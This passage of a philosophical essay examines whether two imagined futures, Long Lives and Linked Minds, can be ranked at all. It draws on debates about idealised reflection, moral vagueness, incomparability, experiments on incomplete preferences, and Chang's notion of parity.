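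The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that ordinary people face a similar limit. She calls an experience transformative if you cannot know what it is like until you have had it, and if having it changes what you care about. Becoming a parent is one example. Another is becoming a vampire. Your friends who have done it all recommend it, but they are vampires now, and you cannot tell what their delight would be like for you. Linked Minds is plainly transformative, and Long Lives may be too by the sixth century.

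This makes it impossible to assign the two futures a value by imagining them, but so far the problem is only ignorance. There would be a gap only if someone who knew both futures from the inside still had no verdict. The change in what people care about is harder to dismiss as ignorance. Suppose that everyone who had lived in Linked Minds preferred it, and everyone who had lived in Long Lives preferred that. A complete description of both experiences would include these preferences, but someone choosing between the futures would still need to know which preferences should count. That question may have no answer, but the reason to think so would have to come from an argument like Carlsmith's rather than from the limits of imagination.

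### Small steps and the hope of convergence

One way to avoid trusting galaxy Joe, proposed by a reader of Carlsmith's essay, is to move towards him through a series of small idealisations, each of which the previous self endorses. A version of you who has slept well and is in no danger decides what to learn next, and that version's successor decides what to do after that. Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to such a process. Each step is what Yudkowsky would call a short-distance extrapolation, at least when measured from the step before.

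Small steps can still add up, however. If each step carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a change that the original person would have rejected, the chance of at least one such change after 100 steps would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Approval by the previous self would not reveal the problem, because that self may already have changed. The reader who proposed small steps expected them to help most early on, when they correct obvious faults, and to leave the hard questions about value for later.

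None of this would matter much if all reasonable ways of reflecting led to the same verdict. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that people have reason to do something only if fully rational people would converge on wanting it done, and he took the agreement that moral argument often produces as a sign that they would. Railton's account relies on the more modest claim that experience can pull a person's desires towards those he would have with full information. For example, a traveller called Lonnie feels wretched and craves milk, although he is dehydrated and needs clear fluids. If he happens to drink clear fluids and recovers, he will tend to want them next time. This is convincing for drinks, because Lonnie notices their effects within hours and can compare them with those of other drinks, but nobody will get that kind of feedback by living through both futures.

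Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that current agreement is weak evidence about where reflection leads. People with different ideals agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, a hedonist may want lives of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who thinks what matters is satisfying preferences may see little value in such lives. Social pressure also produces agreement that reflection would not. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

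The essay uses the analogy of people who set out from the same spot in different directions. If their directions differ by 5 degrees, they are about 0.9 metres apart after 10 metres and almost 9 miles apart after 100 miles. The analogy shows that being close now is little evidence of being close later, but it assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. People who leave different villages to look for the same lake may move apart for hours and still meet on the shore. Forethought accepts that superintelligent advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic, which would remove many moral disagreements. But it argues that people who start from different values and reflect in different ways might still diverge without anyone making a mistake.

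The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* (CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal) suggests that agreement becomes harder the further one extrapolates. Like the travellers on Alexander's train lines, a Marxist and a fundamentalist Christian may get along in everyday life and still want irreconcilable universes. The post therefore recommends finding what people have in common before extrapolating. One reader replied that a good extrapolation would be based on how people respond to particular situations they could live in, rather than on ideological slogans. That might bring the Marxist and the Christian closer together. It would help less with Ana and Ben, who disagree because of what happened to them, not because of ideology.

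Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, go further and reject altogether the assumption that rational agents would settle on the same values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability, and were free from bias and coercion. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence, and Yudkowsky's proposal is one of their main examples. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to obtain a different but equally consistent geometry. Following Richard Rorty, they describe moral progress as sewing a quilt from unlike pieces, whereas their opponents see it as getting a clearer view of something already there. They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold the pieces together, and that an AI should fit the norms of the community it works in.

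The comparison with geometry shows that one can design AI without assuming convergence. It does not show that one is free to choose whether to assume it, because whether people would agree under better conditions is partly a question of fact. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this elsewhere in the paper, where they call for empirical study of the question and cite disagreements that education and information have failed to remove. Those disagreements count against convergence but do not refute it, because the people involved have never had anything like ideal conditions.

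Ana and Ben could reflect for a million years and still disagree without either having a gap in their values. Their disagreement would show that humanity has no shared verdict for an AI to find, and it would make a quilt-like arrangement attractive wherever people can live differently. Everyone might instead agree after reflection that neither future is better and that the two are not equal, in which case reflection would have converged on a gap.

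### Reflection as a way of tracking an answer

Moral realists, who think that some things are good independently of what anyone would want, can reply to Carlsmith that one way of reflecting is better than another because it is more likely to reach the truth. David Enoch has argued that idealisation makes sense only on such a view. Similarly, people put a new battery in a watch because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not make the reading wrong.

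Sobel answers that a subjectivist has a simpler reason to idealise, namely that a desire should concern the option as it would really be. Someone who wants to know which of two ice creams she prefers should rinse the toothpaste from her mouth before tasting, even though there is no independent fact about which flavour she ought to like. This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only the part of idealisation that supplies information, and so doesn't help if she has tasted both flavours properly and still cannot rank them.

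Realists can still answer at that point that one option may be better even if no amount of tasting reveals it. Yudkowsky left room for this by claiming that extrapolation would find any chain of moral reasoning that would persuade every human who listened with an open mind, though he doubted that there was one. But realists have no list of true values to check a method of reflection against, so they may be no better than subjectivists at telling insight from brainwashing. Realism also doesn't imply that the independent truth includes a ranking for every pair of options. If it included none for Long Lives and Linked Minds, a mind that reflected perfectly would report that the two were unranked.

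## Vague value words and borderline cases

It can also be unclear whether a word applies to a case that everyone foresaw. People have always known that men lose their hair gradually, yet competent speakers may be unable to say whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If "permissible" and "better" have borderline cases too, they could leave a comparison unsettled even when nothing about the options is new.

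The classic illustration is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap and attributed to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived around 400 BCE. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, presents it as three statements that seem true but contradict one another:

1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. Adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap.
3. One grain does not make a heap.

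Anyone who accepts the first two can remove 9,999 grains one at a time and must still call what is left a heap.

Linked Minds allows a moral version. Suppose the people of a town share every thought, feeling and memory for a set number of minutes a day. At one minute a day, they plainly still lead individual lives. One more minute never seems enough to change that. Yet at 1,440 minutes, the whole day, nobody has a private thought, and no individual lives seem to be left.

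Now suppose that Linked Minds is better than Long Lives as long as people lead individual lives, and worse once they do not. One minute also seems too short to make the better future the worse one, so the paradox applies to "better" too. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, distinguishes vagueness from moral uncertainty about how much something matters, although the two often occur together. Someone could be certain that individual lives matter enormously and still find no minute at which they end.

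Words that depend on more than one scale can also be vague. In *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, Dougherty asks who is balder, a man with 1,000 hairs spread over his head or one with 1,500 clustered above his ears. "Better" may be vague in the same way when two options have different strengths. John Broome holds that all supposed incomparability is vagueness of this kind.

### Four theories of the borderline

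Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, holds that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot locate. On this view, there is a last minute at which the townspeople still lead individual lives, perhaps the 611th. Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that the boundary depends on how a whole community uses the word. Slightly different usage would have put the boundary at 610, so someone who correctly guesses 611 could easily have made the same guess and been wrong, which makes the guess luck rather than knowledge. The theory keeps ordinary logic, in which every statement is true or false, but many philosophers can't believe that such loose usage fixes an exact minute. *Vagueness* (Watson 2026) offers a revised epistemicism intended to fit people's intuitions better while keeping that logic.

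Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, say that usage leaves several boundaries admissible. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If the admissible boundaries run from 400 to 900 minutes, it is true that people lead individual lives at 300 minutes, but neither true nor false that they do at 600. The claim that one minute never matters is false, because each admissible boundary falls at some particular minute. So it is true that there is a last minute of individual life, although no statement naming that minute is true, which critics find hard to accept.

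The theory gives a similar result for the two futures if the permissible weights are the admissible ways of making "better" precise. The ranking reverses at a weight of 0.5 on length of life, so none of the three judgements is true on every permissible weighting, and the pair is a gap. But on each weighting, one of the three relations holds, so a supervaluationist can accept both gaps and trichotomy.

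On degree theories, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. Suppose the statement that people lead individual lives is fully true up to 400 minutes and then loses 0.002 for each extra minute, so that it is 0.6 true at 600 minutes and reaches 0 at 900. The claim that a given minute makes no difference is always at least 0.998 true, which explains why it is so tempting, but 500 losses of 0.002 add up to 1. An obvious objection is that 0.6 looks as arbitrary as the 611th minute. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, distinguishes a borderline case of wrongness from an act that is wrong to some intermediate degree. Similarly, if "Linked Minds is better" were half true, it would not follow that Linked Minds is slightly better, or that the futures are tied.

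The remaining theory holds that the world itself is vague. Elizabeth Barnes's test for this kind of vagueness is whether it would remain if we knew everything and spoke a language perfectly suited to describing reality. Keil (2013), in *Introduction*, reports that Bertrand Russell, Michael Dummett and David Lewis thought the idea unintelligible, and that a growing minority of philosophers now defend it. On one version, a borderline statement is either true or false, but reality does not settle which.

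### Schoenfield's argument for vagueness in the world

Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, observes that people lie awake over whether an act is permissible, but even an apple enthusiast won't lie awake wondering whether a reddish-orange apple is really red. She argues that theories of vagueness designed for words like "red" and "bald" cannot explain why moral questions trouble people in this way.

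Her conclusion is conditional. It assumes robust moral realism, the view that moral truths are necessary and that moral properties belong to the deep structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks about them. It also assumes that some moral questions are vague. For example, a father in a park may look away from his two-year-old for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second seems to be the limit. The argument then runs:

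1. Moral vagueness comes from language, from ignorance or from the world.
2. If it comes from language, small changes in how people use "permissible" either change what the word refers to or do not.
3. They do not change it.
4. If they do not, the vagueness is in the world after all.
5. Moral vagueness does not come from ignorance.
6. Therefore, it is in the world.

Schoenfield uses an example to argue that small changes in use cannot change what "permissible" refers to. Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word. The couple, who are expert philosophers of language, work out from the data that the word applies to this abortion, and they are relieved. A realist should think this an absurd way to find out whether an abortion is permissible, though it would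 be a sensible way to find out whether a man is bald.

If the reference of "permissible" stays fixed when usage changes, something other than usage must fix it. One candidate is naturalness, which on David Lewis's account makes some properties easier to refer to than others. If a single precise property were the most natural, "permissible" would refer to exactly that property and would not be vague. If several were equally natural, usage would favour some over others, so the reference would shift with usage again. The realist could insist that usage makes no difference even then. But then the word could remain imprecise even if people agreed about every case, and Schoenfield concludes that the imprecision must lie in morality itself.

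She thinks explaining vagueness as ignorance also fails, because Williamson's account of that ignorance assumes that small changes in how a word is used move its boundary, so the anthropologist case is a problem for it too. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor have expressed some sympathy for the idea that a kind of lottery determines which precise property a vague word refers to. But it is hard to see why finding out which property was selected should affect what Cheryl does.

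Schoenfield admits that her list of options may be incomplete and that she has not defended vagueness in the world against its critics. Someone who finds such vagueness unintelligible can treat her argument as a reason to reject robust realism or to deny that morality is vague. Pruss (2022) agrees that we could redefine "bald" without losing anything but could not do the same with obligation. He refuses to give up classical logic, and concludes that robust realists need a new kind of epistemicism, in which obligation has sharp limits and our ignorance of them has nothing to do with words.

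### Whether language can explain it after all

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, tries to show that the vagueness of moral words can come from language alone, even if the words keep their reference when usage changes. He suggests that "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to blame people for the acts we call wrong. A community that applied the word a little more loosely, but still used it to assign blame, would be referring to the same property. The word could still be vague, because several precise properties (wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on) might make blame equally rational. Usage would not settle which of them the word refers to, because on Sud's account, how people apply the word to particular acts does not help fix its meaning.

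Schoenfield anticipated such an account and argued that the vagueness would survive in a perfect language, and so be in the world. Sud replies that her test is too easy to pass. Two new words, "elecuark" and "quarton", could be introduced with the sole instruction that one refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark. Statements using them would be indeterminate because nobody has settled which word refers to which property, even though the words name only fundamental properties and the particles themselves are perfectly definite. The reply seems right, but Sud's account needs a great many precise moral properties that differ only in where their boundaries lie. He acknowledges that realists may not find this attractive.

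Wen defends the view that reference does shift with usage. The survey would settle Cheryl's question only if usage alone determined what "permissible" applies to, and Wen thinks factors beyond speakers' control contribute too. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, defends a sharp but unknowable boundary against objections like Schoenfield's. Wen draws on his work to add that Cheryl might learn from the survey which property the word refers to without learning whether the abortion has it. These replies explain why she shouldn't expect an answer by morning. But they do less to remove the realist's discomfort, because where the boundary falls would still depend partly on how people happen to talk.

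### Constantinescu's dilemma for non-naturalists

Moral non-naturalists are realists who hold that moral properties depend on natural ones, such as pain, but are not reducible to them. Some appeal to vagueness to explain why moral disagreements persist even though there are moral facts. Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* that this appeal also creates a problem for their view. His example is Abe, a therapist who has promised to spend the weekend with his family and gets a call from a desperate patient. It is clearly permissible for Abe to give the patient one hour and clearly impermissible to give him eight. If two hours is a borderline case, the property of being permissible is either vague or sharp.

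If permissibility is a vague property, speakers' judgements might help determine what falls in the borderline region, as Stewart Shapiro has proposed for vague words generally, but morality would then depend partly on what people think. Alternatively, a vague property might cover a range of precise ones without definite limits, as "blue" covers many shades. Permissibility would then amount to a long list of specific properties, and if those were natural, it would be reducible to natural properties. A non-naturalist can reply that the specific properties are moral too, but that means accepting sharp moral properties.

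If permissibility is sharp, there may be many versions of it that differ minutely, as on Sud's account, or one version with a hidden boundary. Constantinescu doubts that a non-naturalist can explain why moral reality would contain many versions. If there is only one, it might be permissible for Abe to stay for exactly four hours, or 1.44 × 10¹³ nanoseconds, but wrong to stay one nanosecond longer. If even a perfect reasoner could not discover this fact, it is unclear how it could give Abe a reason to leave, since a reason should be able to justify what someone does. Constantinescu then imagines Mia, who can perceive the boundary and praises Abe if he leaves just before it but blames him if he leaves just after. Constantinescu thinks this is unjust, and proposes that two things cannot differ greatly in their moral properties unless they differ greatly in their underlying natural properties.

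This principle is open to doubt, because changing one symbol can make a valid proof invalid even though validity depends entirely on the symbols. Alternatively, a non-naturalist could accept the principle and say that Abe's extra nanosecond is only very slightly wrong, so Mia should barely blame him. Constantinescu allows that non-naturalism might survive in an altered form.

He thinks opponents of realism can explain borderline cases more easily. If moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, a borderline case can be one in which a sensible person feels torn. But Gamester shows that expressivists, who hold this view, have a problem. They usually say that calling "linking is wrong" true is just another way of saying that linking is wrong. If the statement were neither true nor false, it would not be true, so linking would not be wrong, and the statement would be false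 after all. Gamester's solution is to treat a moral question as indeterminate when inquiry cannot resolve it. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question indeterminate. Gamester is unsure how much cash is in his wallet, for example, but he doesn't think the amount is vague. His proposal lets expressivists talk about borderline cases without claiming that the world itself is vague, and it is compatible with several views about whether borderline statements are true.

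### Hidden answers, stipulations and unsettled facts

If epistemicism is right, vagueness never produces a gap. There is an exact minute at which Linked Minds stops being the better future, and an AI that declared the futures tied because it could not find that minute would almost certainly be wrong. On Williamson's version, the minute depends on how people use words. A language model trained on billions of pages has more information about that than any anthropologist, and it might even estimate the minute well. But choosing a future for everyone based on word use would face the same objection as Cheryl's night with the survey data.

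If vagueness comes from language and reference follows usage, people may settle the matter by stipulation. The town could define an individual life as one with at least fourteen unshared hours a day without getting any fact wrong. But that definition would not show that a life with thirteen is worse. Similarly, the law sets 18 as the age for watching pornography, but, as Constantinescu notes, nobody thinks the harm stops on a person's 18th birthday. To decide which life is better, the town would also have to stipulate what counts as "better", and that seems closer to abandoning the question than answering it.

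Sud's account helps explain this, although it is also a theory about language. If the way people usually apply a moral word to particular cases doesn't fix what it refers to, agreeing to apply it differently won't make it more precise. The town could coin a new, exact word, but the old question would remain. Sud suspects that "being a person" and "being conscious" are like moral words in this way. If "individual life" is too, the fourteen-hour definition wouldn't even settle when individual lives end.

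If the vagueness is in the world, no stipulation can remove it. The town could still limit sharing to ten hours a day, and having a rule might be wise, but the rule would not settle whether the future the town had chosen was better than Long Lives. Even an AI that knew every fact could report only that the question had no settled answer.

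## Incomparable options and the small-improvement argument

If "better" is vague, it may be neither true nor false that Long Lives is better than Linked Minds. Many philosophers who believe in gaps make the stronger claim that it is false that Long Lives is better, false that it is worse, and false that the two are equally good. If the two futures do not compare in any other way, they are incomparable.

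*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) defines two options as incomparable with respect to some consideration if no positive value relation holds between them in that respect. A relation is positive if it describes how two things do compare. "Better than" is positive, but "not better than" isn't, because an option that is not better may be worse or equally good.

Options can be comparable even if they lack a common unit. The Pythagoreans discovered that no unit fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer than the side. Similarly, there may be no common unit for years of life and shared memories, so nobody could say how many years one memory is worth. Linked Minds could still be better than a future in which everyone lives one day longer than they do now.

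Incomparability also differs from trumping, in which any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Perhaps no quantity of chocolate could make up for losing the use of a little finger. If connection trumped length of life in this way, Linked Minds would be better however many years Long Lives offered, so the two options would be comparable. People who refuse to sell a friendship at any price sometimes say that friendship and money cannot be compared. Chang points out that if the two were incomparable, neither would outrank the other. These people seem to believe instead that friendship is worth far more.

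### The argument and its history

The best-known argument for incomparability takes two options that seem hard to rank and improves one of them slightly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa used it in 1974 against the axiom that preferences are complete. In his example, a man offers a fairly virtuous wife $1,000 to spend a weekend with him. She hesitates, and still hesitates when he raises the offer to $1,500, although she would certainly prefer $1,500 to $1,000.

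In the 1980s, Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit applied the argument to value. Raz used the legal and musical careers described earlier. Parfit imagined a literary prize for which the candidates include a First Poet and a Novelist, neither worse than the other. A Second Poet is slightly better than the First, but it doesn't seem to follow that the Second Poet is better than the Novelist.

For the two futures, the improvement can be one extra healthy year:

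1. Long Lives is neither better nor worse than Linked Minds.
2. Long Lives with 1,001 years is better than Long Lives with 1,000.
3. Long Lives with 1,001 years is not better than Linked Minds.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.
5. Therefore, Long Lives is neither better than Linked Minds, nor worse, nor equally good.

The reasoning is valid. If the two futures were equally good, the extra year would make Long Lives better, which premise 3 denies. But the conclusion is only that none of the three familiar relations holds. Incomparability follows only if one also assumes trichotomy, and people who believe in parity, a proposed fourth relation, reject that assumption.

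The permissible weightings show how the premises could all be true. Suppose the extra year raises the score for length from 9 to 9.01.

| Weight on length | Long Lives | With one extra year | Linked Minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.0 | 6.004 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.505 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 7.006 | 6.0 |

If one option is better than another only when it scores higher on every permissible weighting, the extra year improves Long Lives but does not make it better than Linked Minds. The extra year would have broken a tie, but it is far too small to close a gap of a whole point. The table only illustrates the argument and does not support it, because it assumes that several weightings are permissible.

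### Whether the premises are true

The second premise is the safest. In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better in one dimension and at least as good in all the others. An extra year meets this condition as long as it makes nothing else worse, so the example has to stipulate that the 1,001st year neither brings boredom nor loosens people's ties to each other.

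The fourth premise depends on using "equally good" strictly, which people seldom do. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, imagine the head of a hiring committee who says that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one of them would then have had the better CV if she had taught one more class. They suggest people may start the small-improvement argument with a coarse standard, on which neither option counts as better, and switch to a finer one when they notice the small improvement. This suggestion works well for CVs but less well for someone who has the extra year in mind from the start and still sees no reason to favour Long Lives.

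Most of the dispute concerns the first and third premises. Donald Regan argued in 1997 that one of the three relations always holds between options, but that people sometimes cannot tell which. On this view, someone who says that neither future is better has mistaken her failure to see a difference for the absence of one. If two jars of different shapes each hold several thousand coins, you may be unable to tell which holds more, even after someone adds a coin to the taller one. The numbers of coins are still comparable, and one jar may hold more than the other. Since you don't know how many coins either jar holds, it is unsurprising that one extra coin doesn't change your judgement.

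Regan argued that practical reason requires a complete ranking. If two options were incomparable, it seems nothing could justify choosing one over the other. But perhaps some choices can't be justified in that way, and our wish for a justification is weak evidence that one exists.

Chang has answered epistemicists like Regan with cases where ignorance is an implausible explanation. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. It would be odd if the coffee had tasted better to her all along without her noticing.

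This reply works well for drinks, but not for futures in which nobody has lived. People who cannot rank Long Lives and Linked Minds are in much the same position as someone looking at the jars. The small-improvement argument therefore gives better support for gaps among familiar options than for a gap between these two futures. Applying it to them with any confidence would require a judge who understood both and still could not rank them after the extra year was added.

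Even a judge like that might be reporting something other than incomparability. Nicolas Espinoza objected in 2008 that the argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy. Suppose "better" is vague and each permissible weighting is one way of making it precise. On every weighting except 0.5, one of the original futures is better, so the first premise is false. At exactly 0.5 they are tied, so the extra year makes Long Lives better and the third premise is false. No weighting makes all the premises true, but each premise is true on some weighting, so each can seem acceptable when considered alone. A person who says "not better" may mean only "not clearly better", in which case everything she says is correct even though nothing is incomparable.

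Johan Gustafsson replied in 2013 that the mere possibility of indeterminacy does not defeat the argument. He also thought the argument failed, but because the particular comparisons it uses may be indeterminate. Nearly every word has borderline cases, and that is no objection to using it in clear ones. A critic therefore needs some reason to think the comparison between these options is a borderline case.

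Dorr and colleagues think the way philosophers present the small-improvement argument is evidence that the comparison is vague. The argument's defenders seldom assert flatly that neither option is better. Parfit wrote that we "might claim" it, and Chang that we "rationally judge" it, much as people hedge about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. However, philosophers hedge about most things, so this evidence is slight.

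### An argument from how comparative words work

Dorr and colleagues also have a more ambitious argument, which would rule out incomparability for every comparative expression. Its conclusion, which they call Comparability, is that whenever it makes sense to ask how funny two people are, one must be at least as funny as the other, and the same holds for every other adjective. If Comparability is true, one of the two futures must be at least as good as the other.

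Defenders of comparability argue partly from inferences that sound valid. "Long Lives is not as good as Linked Minds" seems to imply that Linked Minds is better, and "Long Lives is no better than Linked Minds" seems to imply that Linked Minds is at least as good. If the two futures were incomparable, both premises would be true and both conclusions false. People don't generally make such inferences from negative statements. For example, nobody infers from "A carburettor is not part of a computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor.

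An opponent could say that the phrase "as good as" presupposes that two things are comparable, so the inferences are safe whenever someone has reason to use it. Dorr and colleagues reply that there is no other sign of this presupposition. Someone can say "Even if Linked Minds is as good as Long Lives, it would cost too much" without taking a position on whether the two are comparable.

Their other main argument starts from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good, which they call Strong Monotonicity. Other adjectives seem to work the same way. For example, if Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, Kara is healthier than Sam. If we cut the salary of a good career as a clarinettist by $10 at a time until the career is no longer good, at some point there is a good career that pays only $10 more than one that is not good. If small improvements work as Raz thought, there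 should be a legal career that is incomparable with both. But that legal career is either good, and so better than the lower-paid musical career, or not good, and so worse than the higher-paid one. Either way, it is comparable with one of them.

Believers in incomparability could accept that small improvements behave differently at the border between good and not good. They would then have to say the same about the borders of "very good" and "extremely good". People also draw these borders in different places on different occasions, so incomparability would have hardly anywhere left to occur.

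*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) responds to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. The most promising reply is probably to deny the principle, and the permissible weightings suggest how it could fail. Suppose a life counts as good if it scores at least 6.5 on every permissible weighting. A life with 6.6 for both length and connection is then good. A life in the original Long Lives is not, because it scores between 6.0 and 7.0 depending on the weighting. It beats the good life when length has a weight of 0.6 and loses when length has a weight of 0.4, so neither life is better on every weighting. The definition can also explain why the principle sounds right. When people say that something is not good, they are usually thinking of something that falls short on every permissible weighting, and the good life is better than anything of that kind.

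This answer requires denying that a good career is better than one that isn't good. That is hard to deny, and Dorr and colleagues say it seems obvious even to people who have no view on Comparability. But their own account also rejects something that sounds right, since it implies that people are speaking loosely when they say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that the two are not equally funny either. Both sides have to explain away some ordinary speech, and it is not clear that believers in incomparability have more to explain away.

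The rules for "better" can also establish only so much about value. Dorr and colleagues accept that logicians may use "stronger than" for a relation that leaves many pairs unranked, because they have stipulated a new meaning. A value theorist could likewise stipulate that one future "outranks" another if every permissible weighting favours it. Grammar could not show that this relation ranks every pair. Whether people choosing a future should care about what is better or about what outranks what would remain a question about values.

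Even if Comparability is true of "better", some gaps remain possible. Dorr and colleagues regard the apparent counterexamples as borderline cases and leave open which theory of vagueness is correct, so a supervaluationist can accept Comparability and still believe in gaps. The argument from language counts only against the bolder claim that all three verdicts are false.

### Experiments on incomplete preferences

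Economists have studied a related question in the laboratory by letting people say that they cannot choose. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, showed participants at the University of St Andrews 26 menus of two to five headsets. The headsets cost about the same but had different strengths. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". One participant in four won a headset from a randomly selected menu, and winners who had put off choosing from that menu paid 50 pence or £1 for the delay.

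The researchers analysed the choices of 282 people. Around a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and these people deferred on almost half of the menus. Among those free to defer, 71 per cent were consistent, meaning that they never chose one headset over a second and elsewhere the second over the first, and their choices never formed a longer cycle. Among those forced to choose, 57 per cent were consistent. People who defer have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves, and correcting for this reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4. The difference was larger among people whose questionnaire answers marked them as indecisive, with 47 per cent consistent when forced to choose and 78 per cent when free to defer. Being forced to choose made almost no difference to the consistency of decisive people.

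In one of the two experiments, participants could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to get more information. But participants deferred about as often in the other experiment, where they learned nothing new.

*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) used bets instead of goods. Participants chose between a lottery with known odds and a bet on the same two prizes with unknown odds, or let a random device decide. About half made choices that do not fit complete preferences, at least on theories that also assume Certainty Independence (roughly, that mixing two options with the same sure prize never changes which one a person prefers). A preference for leaving the choice to chance might produce the same pattern, so a second experiment tested whether people would pay a small amount to use the device. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report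 that half of those who repeatedly used the device would never pay, which suggests that they could not compare the bets. About a third always would.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked people more directly whether they could rank their options. Their 639 main participants, recruited online, compared bets on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One bet, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank one bet higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their other answers and later use those estimates to pick a bet for them, which gave them a reason to admit not knowing.

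Of these participants, 39 per cent gave the "don't know" answer at least once, but it made up 2 to 3 per cent of all answers. Uncertainty about the odds explained little of this. Among people who felt sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent gave the answer at least once, compared with 43 per cent of those who felt unsure. Telling a separate group the exact odds did not change the share. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mostly unsure how much risk they wanted to take. When the bets were more complex and ambiguous, the share rose to 76 per cent.

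The same participants also made every comparison without the option of answering with a tie or "don't know", and 95 per cent of them reversed at least one preference that they had stated outright. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as signs that people have incomplete preferences without noticing. Carelessness could also produce reversals in a session with 100 comparisons. But people tended to reverse themselves on the same questions that others answered with "don't know", which supports Nielsen and Rigotti's interpretation.

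These results make it hard to maintain that everyone has complete preferences and that choices simply reveal them. They also suggest that forced choices contain some noise that a "don't know" option would remove. A person who compares two answers from a language model without such an option faces the same forced choice as the forced group.

But a preference is an attitude and a verdict is a true judgement, so either can exist without the other. Someone may have no preference between two bets even though simple arithmetic shows that one pays more on average. Ana firmly prefers Long Lives, and she would still prefer it if the pair were a gap. For the same reason, the fact that 61 per cent of Nielsen and Rigotti's participants ranked every pair does not show that every pair had a true ranking. Full-information accounts do tie what is good for people to their preferences, but only to those they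 would have if fully informed, which no experimenter can observe. If everyone on Earth answered "I don't know how I rank them" when asked about the two futures, Regan could accept the result and still say that one was better.

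## Parity as a fourth relation between options

The small-improvement argument establishes incomparability only if trichotomy is true. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues that trichotomy is false because options can stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Options on a par are comparable, although neither is better and they are not equally good.

A philosopher who recognised only two relations, better and worse, would call any two equally good things incomparable. He would have overlooked equality, and Chang thinks that believers in trichotomy may have overlooked a relation too. The analogy shows that trichotomy is not true by definition, but not that it is false. Anyone can give an example of two equally good things, such as two identical cups of tea, and a defender of parity needs examples that are nearly as convincing.

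The dispute matters because Chang, like Regan, holds that a choice can be justified only if the options are comparable. If parity exists, options on a par are comparable, so a choice between them could be justified. *Hard Choices* calls a choice hard when each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall, and argues that in typical cases the options are on a par.

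### The chaining argument

Chang argues for parity by comparing artists for their creativity:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable.
3. A series of sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the one before by a small amount in a single respect.
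4. If two artists are very different but comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable.
5. Therefore, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Since premise 1 excludes the three familiar relations, Mozart and Michelangelo must compare in a fourth way.

The first premise relies on the small-improvement argument, so it has the same difficulties. The second is hard to dispute, and it refutes the idea that a composer and a sculptor are incomparable just because they work in different arts.

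The third premise requires that no step in the series introduce a new consideration. A lawyer whose salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600 will at some point join the upper class, which may matter to her apart from the money. Chang replies that one can often avoid this problem, for example by improving one option a little while making the other a little worse, and that her argument needs only one series that works. For the two futures, the series might start with a future clearly worse than Long Lives, in which people live ordinary lifespans and can share one faint mood a year. Each step would add a little more sharing until the series reached Linked Minds. But the first shared memory might bring a kind of intimacy that no number of shared moods could, so the premise is less secure here than it is for sculptors.

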